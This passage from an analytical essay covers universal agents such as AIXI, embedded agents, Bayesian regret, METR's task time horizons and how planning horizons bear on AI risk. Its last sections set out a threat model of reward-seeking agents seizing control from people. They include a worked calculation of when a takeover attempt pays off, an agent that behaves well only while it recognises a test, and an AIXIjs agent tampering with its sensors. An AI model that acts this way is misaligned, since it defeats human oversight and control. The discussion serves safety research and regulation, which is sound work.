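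### An agent outside the world it models

Another objection is that AIXI cannot exactly model a world that contains itself or another agent like it. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments (with the slight extension described earlier), and no program can compute AIXI. AIXI can give some probability to a world in which all reward stops once a certain computer breaks. But it treats its own actions as free choices that come from outside that world, so it cannot represent that the computer makes those choices.

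This matters more over years than over a game of chess. Over ten years, a real system's operators may copy it, modify it or shut it down. Genewein and colleagues expect that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies that share memories and act in parallel.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", which are hypotheses about the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so each action can change its beliefs about the rest of the world. The prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and two similar agents take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated ones. The agent therefore starts with some tendency to expect similar agents to behave as it does.

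The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting, so both copies get 1. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it believes the other copy will match its choice with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7.

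To include itself among its hypotheses, the agent needs a reflective oracle, the same hypothetical device that Kim and Lee use for AIQI. The paper proves that several such agents converge to an "ε-subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best according to its own beliefs about the universe and itself.

This result answers the objection that a universal agent cannot consistently include itself in its world. But the guarantee still concerns behaviour in the limit, and no ordinary computer can run the agent exactly. The guarantee is also subjective. As with Bayes-optimality, a policy that is best according to the agent's own beliefs may actually be far from the best.

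### What unlimited computing can clarify

In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defends studying agents with unlimited computing power. He argues that if nobody can state a program that would solve a problem even in principle, people are confused about what solving it involves. For example, Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a supposed chess-playing machine must have a human operator, could not have written a chess program without first understanding that a player can search a tree of possible moves. With that idea in hand, the remaining problem is to search efficiently.

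Yudkowsky makes the same argument about AI alignment. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer, so faster hardware cannot be the only thing missing. Some universal agents also fail in ways that more computing would not fix. Hutter's agent that works forever and never takes its holiday has unlimited computing and a perfect model of its environment. It fails because of how its goal treats an infinite future, and someone studying practical systems could easily have mistaken this for poor planning.

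The chess example also shows how much such an analysis omits. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, with better heuristics and learned estimates of which positions are promising. An unbounded solution can show that a goal makes sense, but not how well any machine will pursue it by a given date.

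Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* surveys, wants a theory that says more about agents that have to learn. A comment in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* states the demand. For any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, Bayesian regret should vanish in the limit under some natural prior. Bayesian regret is the value an agent loses by not knowing its environment, averaged over the prior:

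BR(m) = Σ_ν w(ν) · (V*_ν − V_ν^π), with value measured over m steps.

In the two-lever example, an agent that tries the right lever once has a Bayesian regret of 0.533/m over m steps, because it wastes one pull if the lever is a dud. That is 0.053 for ten steps and about 0.0005 for a thousand. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, with equal weights on the two environments, the regret is 1/2 for every m. Kosoy's demand therefore rules out priors that give much weight to such pairs of environments, including the universal prior.

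Here, "in the limit" means as the agent looks further ahead, not as it grows older. A rate such as 0.533/m turns the limit statement into a guarantee for any chosen number of steps, so regret bounds can serve as finite tests, unlike the limit criteria. According to the same comment, deep reinforcement learning also satisfies bounds of this kind, but nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. Until these are known, the bounds cannot certify a particular system.

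Kosoy also questions the assumption, used in most results about universal agents, that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In an abstract for a talk at the University of Sydney, she writes that almost every real phenomenon lies outside the class of hypotheses a learner can effectively use, because the world is too computationally complex. AIXI avoids this problem only because it has unlimited computing power. The partial models described earlier, which leave some of the environment unspecified, come from this line of work.

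### Finite measures in use

Legg and Joel Veness turned the Legg-Hutter score into a practical test in the early 2010s. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, let each agent interact with each program for a limited number of steps, and averaged the rewards. Random sampling automatically gives short programs more weight, so complicated environments almost never appear. In a million samples, the chance of drawing a particular environment that needs a 30-bit program is about one in a thousand. The test is now mainly of historical interest.

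Current evaluations mostly use tasks that people are paid to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to that time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

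METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for models released from 2019 to 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test's hardest tasks. Human times for long tasks were also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

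In November 2026, METR released a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

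Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

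OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they still perform unevenly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that required writing complex inference code, the software that runs finished models.

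None of these measures translates directly into the ten-year definition of superintelligence. Ten years of one expert's work is about 20,000 hours, almost 11 doublings from a 12-hour horizon. The combined work of 10,000 experts over that time is 200 million hours, or 24 doublings. METR's unit measures how long one person takes, not what a coordinated group can do, so it does not determine which figure to use. The definition also requires a system to win reliably, while the horizon marks a 50% chance of success. If a model's chance of failure were the same in each hour of work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would mean a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

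### Task length is not a discount horizon

METR's time horizon measures what a system can do, in units of human working time, whereas the effective horizon H_t(ε) measures how many of its own steps ahead an agent gives significant weight to rewards. A pocket calculator can finish in one operation, without any planning, a sum that takes a person an hour. A badly programmed agent with γ = 0.999999 may fail at a task that takes a person one minute, even though it gives weight to rewards millions of steps away.

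A model that fails at a constant rate can be hard to tell apart mathematically from an agent that discounts geometrically, because its chance of still being on track after k steps is γ^k for some γ, the same form as the discount. But better training can lower the failure rate, which depends on the model's abilities, while leaving a discount factor unchanged, since that is part of the agent's goal.

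A task horizon can become enormous without any change in how far ahead the model plans. One definition of the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of human experts. Suppose the model is better on short tasks but loses its lead as tasks get longer, and both success rates are straight lines when plotted against the number of doublings in task length. If the model's lead at one minute is 2 units and shrinks by 0.5 with each doubling, the lines cross after four doublings, at 16 minutes. If the lead shrinks by only 0.05, they cross after 40 doublings, at about two million years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a figure, equal to more than 800,000 years. A horizon that long means the two lines are nearly parallel, not that the model can plan for 800,000 years.

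### Does danger require an infinite horizon?

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues made planning horizons central to their approach to AI regulation in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They focused on "long-term planning agents", which choose plans by how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. If the goal is reward, a capable enough agent has a reason to take control of the source of the reward and stop people from interfering.

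They also argued that testing cannot establish that such an agent is safe. An agent that can recognise a test may behave well until the test is over. If it can't recognise the test, a test that gives it a real chance to take control is dangerous. They therefore proposed that governments prevent developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents at all.

This argument needs a long horizon, but not an infinite one. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per day under human supervision. It could instead spend k days without reward on an attempt to seize control, which succeeds with probability p and then gives a reward of 1 per day. If the attempt fails, the agent gets nothing more. With a horizon of m days and equal weights, the attempt has the higher expected reward if p(m − k) > 0.6m, that is, if p is above 0.6 and

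m > p · k/(p − 0.6).

The agent prefers to attempt a year-long plan with a 90% chance of success only if its horizon is longer than three years. At 70%, the horizon must be longer than seven years, and at 65%, longer than thirteen. If the chance is 60% or less, no horizon is long enough. Above these thresholds, a longer horizon does not increase the danger, because the agent already prefers to make the attempt.

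A faster agent needs a shorter horizon. If it works ten times faster, the three-year plan takes about 110 days. This makes a short planning horizon a weak safeguard against a superintelligence, which by Genewein and colleagues' definition works at least ten times as fast as the experts. Limiting the horizon protects people only if the limit is shorter than the time the agent would need to do serious harm and benefit from it.

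The AIXIjs agent shows the same threshold on a small scale. It tampered with its own sensors only once the chance to do so came within its six-step look-ahead, so observers who stopped the experiment before then would have seen only a well-behaved agent.

None of this requires the agent's performance to approach the optimum. An agent could stay 0.05 below the optimum forever, fail every limit criterion, and still carry out a three-year plan with a 90% chance of success. Limit optimality also does not make an agent safe. An agent that meets the criteria in all computable environments keeps experimenting, including with actions that may do irreversible harm.

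It is less clear how far the argument covers current systems. Developers train a network to predict text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning, without specifying a discount function that sets how far ahead the finished system should plan. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far such training leads models to make decisions in the way the theory describes. They also say that today's models have clear limitations in robust planning and continual learning. A system may also complete a task that takes people weeks because it was instructed to, without preferring anything that happens after the task ends. Evaluators would therefore need to measure how long a plan the system can carry out separately from how far into the future its own preferences extend. METR's and OpenAI's figures measure success at assigned tasks, so they are relevant only to the first of these.
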